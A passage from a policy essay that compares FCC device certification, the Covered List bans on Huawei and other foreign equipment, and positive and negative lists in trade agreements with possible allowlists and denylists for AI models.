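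It can be hard to decide which class a change belongs to. A radio engineer can usually tell which measurements a circuit change might affect and repeat only those, but an AI developer often cannot tell which test results a change to a model might affect. Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals on unrelated dangerous subjects, and the developer may not notice without testing for it. A Class I update to a model would therefore still need a broad set of tests, even if the developer did not have to file the results. Automated tests are cheap enough to repeat for every release, but long trials with human experts are not. A regulator might require the automated tests each time and the trials only for updates whose scores moved by more than a set amount.

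Under FCC rules, anyone who modifies an approved device without permission from the company that holds the approval becomes responsible for the device's compliance. A similar rule for open-weight models would make whoever fine-tunes and deploys a model responsible for the result. This would be fair to the original developer, but hard to enforce against thousands of people who modify models and may never identify themselves.

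### Building on an approved module

A laptop maker does not usually need a new certification for the Wi-Fi radio in each new laptop. It can buy a modular transmitter that the manufacturer has already had approved. This is a self-contained radio that needs only power and an input signal. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2025) explains that the finished product needs no further authorization if it follows the terms of the module's approval. Those terms may specify, for example, the antenna or the distance from the user's body. The laptop's label identifies the module inside it by FCC ID.

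Most AI products are built in a similar way, with one company's model inside another's software. Under a modular rule, a small firm could build a medical scheduling service on an approved model without applying for approval itself. There would be far fewer applications, and small firms would be spared much of the burden that NTIA was worried about.

But the module rules work because engineers design modules to behave the same in any host. A module generally has its own shielding and power regulation, and buffers its input so that an unusual signal from the host cannot push its transmissions outside the limits. An AI model's behavior, however, depends heavily on the product around it. The same model may be harmless when it answers questions about appointments and dangerous when another firm gives it confidential files, the ability to run code and instructions to act without supervision.

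A modular approval for AI would therefore need terms about the host product, such as which tools the model may use and which filters must stay on. A developer can enforce some of these terms on a model it runs on its own servers but not on a downloaded copy, so modular approval suits open-weight models less well. A module can also carry a problem into every product that contains it. Until the FCC (2025) closed the gap that October, approved devices could contain modules from companies on its Covered List of equipment and services judged an unacceptable security risk.

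### Weak laboratories

Certification bodies work largely from test reports, so the reliability of an approval depends on the laboratory that tested the device. In 2025, laboratories in China tested about 75% of certified devices, according to the FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2025), although they made up only 171 of roughly 636 recognized laboratories. In 2024, according to a testing company's comments cited by the FCC, US laboratories tested 3.6% of devices, and those in countries with mutual recognition agreements tested another 12.5%.

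These laboratories all needed accreditation, but accreditors assess technical competence, not whether an owner poses a security risk. In May 2025 the FCC barred laboratories, certification bodies and accreditors if a "prohibited entity" controls them or holds at least 10% of their shares or votes. The term covers governments that the Commerce Department classes as foreign adversaries, including those of China and Russia, and companies on the Covered List and several other federal lists. The FCC already had an allowlist of laboratories, and the rule added a denylist of owners. The FCC estimated that the new paperwork would cost 706 organizations a total of under $800,000 a year.

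By April 2026 it had refused or withdrawn recognition from 21 or 23 laboratories; its order gives both counts. The testing figures are broken down by country, not by owner, so they do not show how much of the testing these laboratories had done. A privately owned laboratory in China can still keep its recognition.

Checking ownership does not reveal whether a laboratory's results are true. In June 2026 the FCC moved to withdraw recognition from SLG-CPC, a laboratory in Dongguan, China, that had admitted to submitting falsified reports. According to the FCC's *In Latest ‘Bad Labs’ Move, Chairman Carr Announces Enforcement Action* (2026), 33 FCC IDs had apparently relied on identical test reports, often for completely different products. The laboratory blamed poor review by its staff. The devices had all received FCC IDs, so the certification bodies had missed the copying too. A reviewer who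 sees one plausible report at a time is unlikely to notice that another product has the same numbers.

The incentives are also poor, because the manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory and can take its next product elsewhere. Certification bodies must be able to test devices themselves, so most or all of them could write the reports they review. The FCC considered stopping them from reviewing reports by laboratories under common ownership, but in 2026 it left the question open. ARRL, the US association of amateur radio operators, has strongly criticized certification bodies for errors and "ill-advised grants", and broadcasters have also raised concerns. Both groups suffer from interference when a bad device is approved, so they have reason to be strict. Neither group gave an error rate in its complaint.

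An AI regulator that relied on outside evaluators would face the same problem if developers could choose and pay them. It could assign evaluators at random or pay them from a common fund. It could also compare reports across applicants, a check that might have exposed the copied data sooner. Publishing full results would help outsiders make the same comparisons, but some results, such as those from tests of whether a model can help make a pathogen, might be too dangerous to publish.

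Stricter rules for laboratories also reduce testing capacity. The FCC acknowledged that its removals had this effect, and its 2026 order created a faster queue for new technologies tested in the United States or in countries that treat US laboratories reciprocally. Most of the order took effect on June 15, 2026 (FCC, 2026). The FCC has also proposed to stop recognizing laboratories in all other countries. According to the 2024 figures, laboratories outside the United States and its mutual recognition partners tested about 84% of devices. Some of these laboratories are in countries that would qualify through trade agreements, but the proposal would still force manufacturers to move most of their testing. There are already few qualified AI evaluators, so a government that excluded many of them might have to accept long delays.

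### Limits that a laboratory can measure

Radio regulators can write most of their requirements as numbers, an advantage that AI regulators lack. US rules cap the output of a typical 2.4 GHz Wi-Fi transmitter at one watt and limit the radio energy that a phone may deposit in a user's head to 1.6 watts per kilogram of tissue. A second laboratory repeating the measurement should get nearly the same answer, and a device that passed last year will usually still pass if nobody has altered it. Anyone with the right instruments can therefore buy a device and check whether its test report is false.

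A model's score on a test of hacking ability depends on the prompts, tools and time that the evaluator gives it. Its practical ability can also grow after approval without any change to its weights, as users find better prompts or connect it to new software. Governments have not agreed on how much hacking ability is too much. An AI regulator could copy the FCC's treatment of updates and modules, but without a stable pass mark its decisions would be slower and easier to dispute.

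The FCC's own program has run into this limit. Measuring a router's emissions can't show whether its manufacturer would help a foreign government spy, so the United States turned to a list of named companies to address that risk.

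## The exclusion of Huawei and ZTE, and how the ban grew

The United States has spent more than a decade trying to keep the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE out of its telephone and internet networks. Both make phones and the equipment that carriers use to run their networks. US officials fear that the Chinese government could use this equipment to spy on Americans or disrupt their communications. The main tool has been the FCC's Covered List, a denylist of named companies. Its history shows how slowly such a list can take effect and how companies get around it.

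### From a warning to a ban

In October 2012 the Intelligence Committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that Huawei and ZTE could not be trusted to be free of Chinese state influence. It urged American carriers to buy from other companies but could not require them to, and it kept part of its evidence classified. The largest carriers mostly avoided Huawei. Many small rural carriers kept buying its equipment because it was cheaper, and some paid with federal subsidies meant for areas that are expensive to serve.

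Congress barred federal agencies from buying equipment from Huawei and ZTE in 2018, and the next year the FCC voted to stop carriers from spending its subsidies on it. In March 2020 the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act required the FCC to publish a list of equipment and services that pose an unacceptable risk to national security or to Americans' safety. The FCC can add an entry only after Congress or one of several national security bodies has made a determination about the equipment.

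The standard of proof is low. The FCC explains that equipment qualifies under the act if it could reroute or expose users' data, could let someone disrupt a network remotely, or otherwise poses an unacceptable risk. Nobody has to show that it has done any of these things. Techdirt's *Surprise* (2022) objected that US politicians had never proved their accusations of spying against Huawei. Dahua, a Chinese camera maker, later complained that the FCC could restrict its older products without showing actual harm. The FCC replied that its procedure still requires a justification and public comment. A low standard lets regulators ban equipment before any harm occurs, which removes one of the main weaknesses of denylists in the economic models, but also makes harmless products easier to ban.

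The first Covered List, published on March 12, 2021, named five Chinese companies. It covered all telecom and video surveillance equipment from Huawei and ZTE. For Dahua, Hikvision and the radio maker Hytera, it covered only equipment used for public safety, the security of government buildings, the surveillance of critical infrastructure or other national security purposes.

For its first 20 months, the list did not keep out new products, because the listed companies could still obtain equipment authorization for them. In November 2021, Congress ordered the FCC to stop granting these authorizations, and the FCC adopted the necessary rule a year later.

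The United States therefore had an allowlist for radio equipment the whole time, and Huawei's products had passed it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, pointed out to the FCC that the agency had granted thousands of authorizations for equipment now on the Covered List. An allowlist stops only the dangers its reviewers look for, and nobody had asked these reviewers to consider espionage.

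The certification system made the ban easier to enforce. New devices already needed certification, so the FCC could also require a signed statement about who had made them. A government that banned a named AI model without a system of prior approval would have no such checkpoint.

### Removing what carriers had already bought

The FCC also required carriers that receive its subsidies to remove listed equipment from their networks. A program commonly called "rip and replace" reimburses small carriers for this work, and it shows what it can cost to ban a product that people already depend on.

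Congress appropriated $1.9 billion at the end of 2020. By February 2022 the estimated cost had risen from $1.8 billion to $5.6 billion, as Techdirt reported. The FCC approved estimates of $4.98 billion, so the first appropriation covered about 38% of that amount. Congress waited until December 2024 to authorize the remaining $3.08 billion as a loan, and the FCC borrowed it in March 2025. The agency later repaid the loan with money from an auction of radio licenses, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* (2026).

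Carriers replaced their equipment slowly until the reimbursement program received full funding. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) covers 126 applications from carriers that had two million or fewer customers when they applied, and a carrier can file more than one application. By June 15, 2026, carriers had certified that they had removed and replaced all the listed equipment under 53 of these applications. In December 2025 the count was 13, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). The increase after full funding suggests that a lack of money had been a large obstacle, though carriers also blamed supply delays, labor shortages and bad weather.

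Most of the remaining carriers missed the May 8, 2026 deadline and received extensions. The FCC granted more extensions later in the year (Neenan, 2026, *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List*). By the end of May, the FCC had received 57,743 claims for payment and approved $1.49 billion, about 30% of the total, so more than half of the projects were unfinished nearly 14 years after the House committee's warning.

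The $5 billion is a real example of the cost of undoing an activity in Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model. It somewhat overstates the loss to society, because carriers received new equipment in place of old equipment they would have had to replace eventually. But much of the expense was avoidable, because carriers would have had far less to remove if the government had turned its warning into a ban in 2012.

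Britain had the same problem with its largest operators. In January 2020 the government decided to cap Huawei's share of the less sensitive parts of 5G networks at 35%. In July it told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, told Parliament that these restrictions would together cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. British operators had to pay to replace the equipment themselves, but they had seven years to do it, long enough for some of it to be replaced as it aged. The US program gave each carrier one year from its first payment, plus any extension.

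Inspectors also have to confirm that the old equipment is gone. In May 2026 the FCC proposed a $14,000 penalty against a company that had refused to let them in. Another provider agreed to pay $11,000 after it could not show that it had properly destroyed its equipment, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*. Replacing an AI model would usually be cheaper than replacing equipment on a cell tower, because it mostly means changing software. But an inspector has little hope of confirming that a company has deleted every copy of a downloaded model, given that a carrier can lose track of even radio cabinets.

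### How restricted equipment kept reaching the market

The ban of 2021 and 2022 left several gaps, and the FCC took years to close most of them.

| Gap | FCC action | Time after the first listing |
|---|---|---|
| New models from listed companies could still gain approval | Ban on new authorizations, November 2022 | 1 year 8 months |
| Subsidiaries and affiliates did not appear by name | Duty to report them, November 2022 | 1 year 8 months |
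| Other companies' devices could contain a listed company's radio module | Ban on such devices, October 2025 | 4 years 7 months |
| Models approved before the ban stayed on sale | Import and marketing ban, June 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| Other companies' devices could contain a listed company's chips | Ban on such devices, in force October 2026 | 5 years 7 months |
| Sellers could put a new brand on an existing device | Relabelling does not lift the ban (2022); disclosure rules under discussion | Partly open |

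The Covered List extends to subsidiaries and affiliates, to stop listed companies from selling through a subsidiary with another name. Listed companies must tell the FCC who their subsidiaries and affiliates are, and every applicant for certification must state whether it is one of them. Other manufacturers still have to work out which suppliers to avoid. *Covered List Roundup*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that there is no central list of the companies whose components trigger the ban. A manufacturer has to know, for example, that the chip designer HiSilicon belongs to Huawei.

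Under FCC rules, a company can put its own brand on an approved device and obtain a new FCC ID without new tests, as long as the device is electrically identical. The FCC receives no statement linking the new ID to the old one. In February 2024, security researchers disclosed that hackers could view video from Eken's doorbell cameras, and an FCC commissioner publicly took up the matter. Twelve days later, a company called Converge Beauty obtained FCC IDs for electrically identical cameras, in a filing signed by Eken employees. Eken was not one of the five listed companies, but a listed company could relabel its devices the same way if it lied about their origin. An outsider comparing names would see no connection.

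The FCC tried to defeat such disguises by interpreting "produced by" broadly. A device counts as produced by Huawei if Huawei had substantial responsibility for any major stage of its creation, including its design, and one device can have several producers. Eagle Electronics, a US maker of radio modules, objected that this could stop American firms from taking over a foreign design and making it secure. It proposed exempting a product if a US company has sole control over its design and software updates and an independent evaluator has checked it. Its competitor Telit Cinterion wanted an even broader definition, covering anyone who signs a device's software or controls its updates. In July 2026 the FCC was still asking for comments on both proposals.

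An AI denylist would raise the same dispute whenever an American company fine-tuned a banned developer's open-weight model. The company would control the new version, but most of what the model had learned would come from the banned developer.

**Components.** The ban on Huawei's routers did not originally apply to other companies' routers that contained Huawei chips. The FCC proposed to close this gap in 2021. It did so for radio modules in 2025 and for "logic-bearing hardware", meaning chips and other parts that process data, in July 2026. The rule took effect on October 13, and within two weeks the FCC barred two products that contained HiSilicon chips.

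Manufacturers' main objection is that they often do not know where their parts come from. Laboratories warned that small manufacturers would have great difficulty tracing their modules, and the wireless industry association CTIA called the term "logic-bearing hardware" too vague to follow. The FCC decided against banning every component from listed companies because manufacturers would have to trace thousands of parts and might raise prices, but it asked for comments on such a ban in the same document.

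The FCC also proposed to make applicants list their products' parts and software. It estimated that the hardware list could cost up to $10,000 per product and that about half of products already meet the requirement. If each of the 33,925 authorizations in 2023 had been for a separate product, hardware lists for the other half would have cost up to about $170 million.

The rule on components generally does not cover software. A partial exception was added in 2024, when the Covered List gained an entry for equipment with built-in security software from Kaspersky, a Russian company. That entry is the closest parallel to a ban on an AI model inside another firm's product, and it shows that a regulator can write such a ban. Violations are harder to detect when the software runs on a remote server and the customer never receives a copy.

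The November 2022 rule did not affect existing authorizations, so shops could keep importing and selling any Huawei or Hikvision model that the FCC had already approved. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told the FCC that these products were often functionally identical to the banned ones. An FCC notice of June 26 (*Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology*, 2026) prohibited further imports and sales of equipment listed in 2024 or earlier. The ban was to begin ten days after official publication, because a longer delay would have encouraged importers to flood the market.

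People who already own the devices may keep using them. For the three companies with use-based entries, the ban applies only when a seller markets the equipment for a restricted use. A shop may therefore still be able to buy a Hikvision camera that a police station may not. An inspector cannot tell from the camera itself which customer it was meant for.

Small sellers lost the most. One security installer told the FCC that it had $28,000 of inventory and that all of its revenue came from Hikvision equipment. Another seller reported $500,000 of inventory. The FCC answered that these losses did not outweigh the risk to national security.

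Finally, some sellers offer unauthorized devices. An FCC campaign has removed more than four million of them from online marketplaces, according to Broadband Communities' *FCC tightens rules on foreign tech components*, though that figure includes devices with no connection to the listed companies. The July 2026 order requires marketplaces to display the FCC ID of certified devices, with some exemptions for older listings, used goods and small sellers.

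### From named companies to whole categories

In December 2025 the Covered List began to change from a list of companies into a list of product types. After a determination by national security officials, the FCC added all foreign-made drones and their critical components. It added foreign-made consumer routers in March 2026. On July 28 it added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" and foreign-made power inverters, which convert the direct current from solar panels or batteries into alternating current for the grid.

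These entries are based on the kind of product and where it was made, instead of who made it. They treat a Taiwanese or Norwegian company the same as a Chinese one, although Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) describes China as the widely understood target.

The law firm Pillsbury explains that the robotics entry covers mobile ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds with their docking station and have sensors, a network connection and software for tasks such as navigation. It excludes vehicles, medical devices and fixed industrial arms. The software can include AI model weights, but the ban applies to the machine, not the model. A robot counts as foreign unless it meets the government's "Buy American" standard, which requires US manufacture and, through 2028, more than 65% domestic content by cost. A robot assembled in the United States mostly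 from imported parts would therefore count as foreign.

The first definition of inverters lasted 23 days. On August 20 the FCC (2026) announced a revision that excluded, among others, inverters that can't connect to the public grid, which the Department of War had decided posed only a local danger. The revision also added inverters designed to accept a communications part. Manufacturers could otherwise have avoided the definition by leaving the part out at the time of sale. A category defined by technical features needs such revisions because manufacturers can redesign products to fall outside it.

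Manufacturers can also lie about a product's origin. In July 2026 the FCC accused Odyssey Robot, a drone company, of falsely claiming that its drones were made in the United States. The agency found out only because the company had voluntarily named an American assembler, which denied having built the drones.

The new entries also conflicted with a rule from October 2025, when the FCC banned all modifications to listed equipment, including software updates, to stop listed companies from altering approved devices. When the FCC listed foreign routers, this rule would have blocked security updates to models already approved, including many in American homes. The FCC waived the rule for these updates on the same day and later extended the waiver to 2029. An AI regulator that banned changes to a listed model could similarly prevent its developer from repairing safeguards for people still allowed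 to use it.

### Why a category ban works as an allowlist

In 2025, a Taiwanese company could sell a new home router in the US once it had been tested and certified. The Covered List mattered only if the company had a connection to a listed firm or used a listed firm's radio module. Since March 2026, the company also needs a conditional approval from the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security. It has to apply and persuade the department that the router does not pose an unacceptable risk. If the department doesn't answer, the company can't sell the router.

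The default rule, the duty to act and the burden of proof are therefore those of an allowlist, although the law calls the document a list of prohibited equipment. A foreign router now has to pass two allowlists, first one for security and then the ordinary one for radio emissions, while a US-made router has to pass only the one for radio emissions.

The security allowlist has no measurable standard like the limits on radio emissions. Conditional approval depends on a security department's judgment, and the applicant must commit to a plan for moving production to the United States, according to *Covered List Roundup*. Outsiders know little about how officials chose the category. Another Wiley alert, *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Consumer Grade Routers to Covered List*, says the FCC's notice attributed the router determination to an interagency body without naming its member agencies.

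The government has announced the following approvals and exceptions, among others. An approval or exemption lets a new model seek ordinary authorization, while a waiver allows only changes to a model that the FCC authorized before the ban.

| Category | Approvals and exemptions | Waivers |
|---|---|---|
| Drones and components | Products on a military list of cleared drones, or with enough US content, until 2028; certain products of SiFly, Mobilicom, ScoutDI, Verge Aero and sees.ai | Software updates until 2029 |
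| Consumer routers | Certain routers from Netgear, Adtran, Amazon, eero, Zyxel and EnGenius; the entire Asus consumer range | Software updates until 2029; some hardware changes for one year |
| Power inverters | Open to application | Some changes, including software updates, until 2029 |
| Advanced robots | Open to application | Some changes, including software updates, until 2029; hardware changes to one product |

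The FCC announced the first router approvals, for Netgear and Adtran, just 22 days after the ban began, and added Amazon and eero eight days later. More notices followed, including one for a single router. The notices list only approvals, so they do not show how many applicants failed or are still waiting.

The approvals also differ in breadth. Telecompaper's *FCC awards conditional exemptions to Zyxel and EnGenius consumer routers* describes permission for specific products. Its *Asus wins Covered List exemption for consumer router line-up* reports that Asus obtained permission for its whole consumer range and expects this to help it sell routers built for the next Wi-Fi standard. Approving a whole range saves work for both sides, but officials must trust the company with products they may not have examined.

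Manufacturers needed hardware waivers because they could not get the parts they had originally used. The FCC allowed AT&T and the manufacturer Sercomm to make limited substitutions in approved routers. Members of two associations of internet providers received the same permission for a year, according to Telecompaper's *FCC issues Covered List waiver for ISP-modified internet routers*. In October 2026 the FCC granted Intel, which uses foreign-made robots in its factories, the first such waiver for a robot, according to TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*.

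This pattern has a drawback that the error-cost example left out. When a government bans a whole category without having reviewers and exceptions ready, companies must plan around temporary permissions, which those with lawyers and a trade association can get more easily. The advantage of a category ban is that it stops unknown manufacturers at once, and a banned company cannot escape it by changing its name.

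### Whether the gains justify the costs

There is no public estimate of how many attacks the Covered List has prevented. The FCC estimated that adding FCC IDs to online listings under its July 2026 order would cost up to $300 million at the start and under $40 million a year afterwards. It did not estimate the cost of redesigning products that contain banned chips, though it expected few companies to be affected. It thought the order's benefits could exceed $1 billion a year. It argued that cyberattacks are so expensive that preventing even 1% of them would save hundreds of millions of dollars, but it gave no evidence that the order would prevent that many.

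The benefit could be large even though there is no estimate of it. Successful espionage is secret, and the ban is partly insurance against sabotage in a future conflict, which would be rare but very damaging. The case for removing Huawei equipment from networks near military bases, for instance, does not depend on an average yearly saving. But this argument can justify almost any ban, so it matters how closely a ban matches the risk.

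Critics object that the newer entries use a product's origin as a substitute for testing it. The best reply is that testing has limits too, because a manufacturer can change how a router behaves with an update after a laboratory has examined it. Britain inspected Huawei's products for nearly a decade and found many faults without settling whether they were safe to use. From 2010 a special center, paid for by Huawei and supervised by British officials, examined the company's equipment and software. In 2019 its oversight board reported serious engineering flaws and said that it could give only limited assurance about the long-term risk. British officials blamed the flaws on poor engineering, not on the Chinese state. The next year US sanctions cut Huawei off from its usual chips, and Britain decided to remove the company's equipment partly because it could no longer be confident about the equipment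 that would follow.

That experience supports judging a manufacturer by who can give it orders. It is a good argument for listing Huawei and ZTE but a much weaker one for banning every foreign router, because a company in an allied country is not under Beijing's control merely because it manufactures abroad. The government has since approved products from several such companies, which suggests that the original ban was much broader than the danger it was meant to address. The FCC acknowledges that some recent determinations include concerns about dependence on foreign supplies, as distinct from compromised communications. Moving a factory to the United States would reduce that dependence but do little about badly written software.

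In January 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had disrupted a network of hijacked routers that Chinese state hackers were using to hide attacks on American infrastructure. Most of the routers were made by Cisco and Netgear, both American brands, and were vulnerable because the manufacturers had stopped issuing security updates for them. A rule requiring updates for as long as a router is in common use would have addressed that weakness directly, wherever the router was made.

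## Positive and negative lists in trade agreements

Trade negotiators have argued for more than thirty years about how to treat services that nobody has assessed yet. When a government promises to admit foreign service companies, it can name the sectors it opens (a positive list) or open every sector except those it names (a negative list). Trade agreements stay in force for decades, so they show what happens under each kind of list when someone invents a new service.

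### How the two kinds of promise work

The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) took effect in 1995 and binds every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Each member has a schedule of the sectors it has opened. In those sectors, it promises market access, which rules out certain kinds of limit (such as a cap on the number of suppliers), and national treatment, which means treating foreign suppliers no worse than its own.

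A country makes both promises separately for four ways of supplying a service: across the border (for instance, over the internet), to customers who travel abroad, through a local branch, and through staff sent from abroad. Each sector therefore has eight entries. "None" means the country keeps no limits, and "unbound" means it promises nothing.

The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), usually called a positive-list agreement, uses a positive list only for choosing which sectors to open. Roy explains in slides on the agreement that within an opened sector, a country may keep only the limits it has listed. A country therefore loses the right to use any limit it forgets to list, although it keeps its freedom in a sector it forgets to list.

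The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) of 1994 reversed the default by opening every sector in Canada, Mexico and the United States except where a country listed a reservation. Kyvik Nordas (2021), in *Services Trade Governance in the Digital Economy*, found the same design in NAFTA's successor, in the agreement between Canada and the European Union, and in the CPTPP, a pact among Pacific countries.

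Countries usually put their reservations in two annexes. The first lists existing restrictions, which a country may keep but not tighten. The second lists sectors in which it may introduce new restrictions later. Many agreements add a ratchet clause to the first annex. If a country has listed a rule that foreigners may own at most 25% of an insurance company, and later raises the limit to 49%, the clause binds the country to the new limit, so it can't go back to 25%.

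A ratchet would be a poor fit for an AI list. If a regulator relaxed a restriction on a model after reassuring tests, it could not restore the restriction when someone found a better way to bring out a dangerous ability.

### Where the comparison with AI lists fails

These lists limit what governments may do. If a service is missing from a country's GATS schedule, foreign companies may still be free to sell it there, and often are, but the government has kept the right to stop them. *How to Design Trade Agreements in Services* (Adlung and Mamdouh, 2013) cites an estimate that GATS commitments are about 2.3 times as restrictive as the rules countries actually apply. An AI allowlist is much stricter, since deploying an unlisted model is already illegal.

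The promises are also easier to escape than a domestic law. Only another government can bring a case at the WTO, and a country can withdraw a promise if it compensates the trading partners harmed by the withdrawal.

The comparison does hold for new inventions. Under either kind of list, someone has to decide whether an old entry covers something its drafters had never seen. If no entry covers it, the default rule applies.

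### A service invented after the list was written

Suppose a country made its trade promises in 1994 and now wants to ban a chatbot that a foreign company sells by subscription over the internet.

Under the GATS, the country first has to find out whether it opened a sector that includes chatbots. Most members described their sectors using a WTO classification list from July 1991, a month before the World Wide Web became public. *Covered or Not Covered* (Zhang 2015) explains that the list has 12 categories and over 150 subsectors, many of them defined by a United Nations product classification from the same year. Its entries under computer services include data processing, database services and a residual "other". A chatbot could plausibly count as data processing, since it processes the text that a customer sends. But a chatbot that gives medical advice might count as a health service, which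 far fewer countries have opened.

The result depends on both the default and the wording:

| What the country wrote in 1994 | May it ban the chatbot now? |
|---|---|
| Positive list, with no entry that fits | Yes |
| Positive list, with data processing opened and "none" under limits | Probably not, if a chatbot counts as data processing |
| Negative list, with no relevant reservation | No |
| Negative list, with a reservation for an existing restriction on computer services | No, unless the ban falls within that restriction |
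| Negative list, with a reservation for future measures on computer services | Yes |

These answers do not cover the exceptions for public order and security, or the rule against discriminating between foreign countries, which applies even in sectors a country has not opened.

The last row matters because a broad enough reservation restores the positive-list default. Adlung and Mamdouh point out that in its agreements with Bahrain, Chile, Morocco and Singapore, the United States reserved the right to limit market access in any way the GATS allows. These agreements use negative lists, but they give a new service no more access to the US market than the US GATS schedule does. Similarly, one broad entry in the US ban on foreign routers turned a denylist into an allowlist for a whole category.

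A positive list can also cover new services. About 30 WTO members adopted an understanding on financial services that requires them to let foreign firms already established in their territory offer any new financial service. An AI allowlist could likewise admit new models automatically in a low-risk category such as translation.

Governments need more foresight to use negative lists than positive ones. Adlung and Mamdouh warn that a government using a negative list may open more than it intended, because the ministries that regulate a sector may not realize that a trade agreement affects them. Countries make mistakes with positive lists too. According to research by Adlung and others, close to 20% of GATS commitments do not fully follow the agreement's drafting rules.

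### When old entries cover online services

Two WTO disputes tested how broadly an entry on a positive list can be read. In both, a country had opened a sector in general terms and later found that the entry covered an online business it wanted to restrict.

In its GATS schedule, the United States opened "other recreational services (except sporting)". Third World Network, a group critical of trade liberalization, noted that the US wrote "none" under limits on cross-border supply. Antigua and Barbuda, which had an online gambling industry, complained that US laws against remote betting broke this commitment. In its appeal, the USTR, the US government's trade office, denied that the entry included gambling. It had argued that "sporting" covered gambling, so the exception excluded gambling from the commitment.

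The United States lost on this point in 2005. The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals from its dispute panels, looked at the 1991 classification that negotiators had used, which put gambling under "other recreational services". Other countries could reasonably have read the US entry the same way, and the private intentions of American negotiators did not matter. The panel had also found that a promise to allow cross-border supply covers every means of delivery, including the internet.

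The ruling also treated a ban as a limit on the number of suppliers. Irwin and Weiler (2008), in *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services (DS 285)*, explain that the Appellate Body equated an apparently domestic regulation with a quota of zero. A government can therefore break its market-access promise with a ban that applies equally to its own companies. Some trade lawyers think this misreads the word "quota" and will make countries more reluctant to promise anything. Public Citizen worried in *The WTO GATS and Gambling Policy* that the ruling exposed US states' gambling bans to challenge, and 29 state attorneys general wrote to the US Trade Representative about it.

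Antigua gained little in practice. The United States kept its restrictions and moved to withdraw the promise. In 2007 an arbitrator allowed Antigua to retaliate by suspending its obligations to protect American intellectual property, up to a value of $21 million a year.

China listed "sound recording distribution services" among the services it opened when it joined the WTO in 2001. In April 2007, the United States began a dispute over several Chinese restrictions on films, music and publications (WTO, 2009). One barred foreign-invested companies from distributing music online. China argued that the entry covered only physical products, such as compact discs, and that online music was a different kind of service.

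The panel disagreed, finding that the ordinary meaning of the words included electronic distribution. The USTR (2009) defended this finding on appeal. The Appellate Body upheld it in December 2009, reasoning that words as general as "sound recording" and "distribution" can come to cover new things, and that an entry without an end date should not be limited to what its words covered at signing.

These rulings show that a positive list is less restrictive than its default rule suggests, because a generic entry also covers new technology that nobody decided to add. An AI allowlist that approved "customer-service chatbots" in 2024 could likewise cover 2027 chatbots that also make payments and write code. A regulator that wants to examine each new ability should list exact versions or state which abilities each entry covers. Generic wording is more useful in a denylist, where it helps the regulator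 catch later variants of what it banned.

### Whether negative lists lead to more openness

Adlung and Mamdouh compared 19 regional agreements with positive lists and 21 with negative lists. For each agreement, they used data on how often the parties' commitments in a sector were better or worse than their existing GATS commitments.

| Average share of sector commitments | 19 positive-list agreements | 21 negative-list agreements |
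|---|---|---|
| Market access better than under the GATS | 26.6% | 57.9% |
| National treatment better than under the GATS | 21.9% | 62.2% |
| Market access worse than under the GATS | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| National treatment worse than under the GATS | 3.5% | 4.7% |

The negative-list agreements contained, on average, about twice as many improvements in market access as the positive-list agreements and nearly three times as many in national treatment. But these simple averages do not adjust for which countries signed, and both groups varied widely. Korea and Singapore improved market access in 62% of cases with a positive list, more than the average negative-list agreement, while Mexico and Nicaragua improved it in only 0.6% with a negative list.

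Adlung and Mamdouh, who worked at the WTO, doubted that the type of list explained the difference. A government that already wants to open its markets may choose a negative list because it has few restrictions to disclose. The negative-list group also included many countries with few GATS commitments, which they could easily improve on. As a counterexample, Adlung and Mamdouh cite Moldova, which opened 147 of about 155 subsectors under the GATS's positive list, while the United States opened 110.

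The sample is another reason for caution. At least one of Chile, Mexico and the United States took part in 20 of the 21 negative-list agreements, so the average partly reflects the practices of those three countries.

Comparing agreements signed by the same country reduces this problem. Japan's six positive-list agreements in the sample improved market access in 29% of cases on average, and its two negative-list agreements did so in about 57%. In a larger comparison published in 2007, Roy, Marchetti and Lim also found that countries promised more in their negative-list agreements than in their positive-list ones. These results make it less likely that a country's general attitude to trade explains the whole gap, but its partners could still explain some of it. Japan's six positive-list partners were all in Southeast Asia, while the other two were Chile and Mexico, which regularly used negative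 lists.

A country's trading partners and domestic conditions seem to affect how much it promises. In *The Economics and Political Economy of Going beyond the GATS*, van der Marel and Miroudot (2012) scored promises in 155 subsectors from 0 to 100 and used regressions to explain why regional agreements from 1995 to 2010 went further than the GATS. Having the European Union or the United States as a partner made a large difference, as did democracy and the supply of workers with mid-level skills. Their main model did not include the type of list, so it can't show how much of the gap between positive-list and negative-list agreements would remain after adjusting for these factors.

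Countries also seem to choose a type of list partly out of habit. *Hubs of Governance* (Kim and Manger, 2016) used a statistical model of how networks change to study agreements signed by Asia-Pacific countries, and found that a country's earlier choice of list strongly influenced its later ones. If habit drives the choice, then the choice depends less on how much a government currently wants to open its markets, which weakens the objection somewhat. But a country's first choice may still have reflected how open it wanted to be.

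The type of list probably has some effect of its own, because a negative list covers sectors that negotiators forgot and services that did not exist yet. Nobody has measured how large that effect is. It would also be hard to isolate the effect of the list when comparing countries that use AI allowlists with countries that use denylists. A government that requires approval for AI models may also be cautious about data, privacy and foreign investment, and any of these could explain why fewer companies launch products there.

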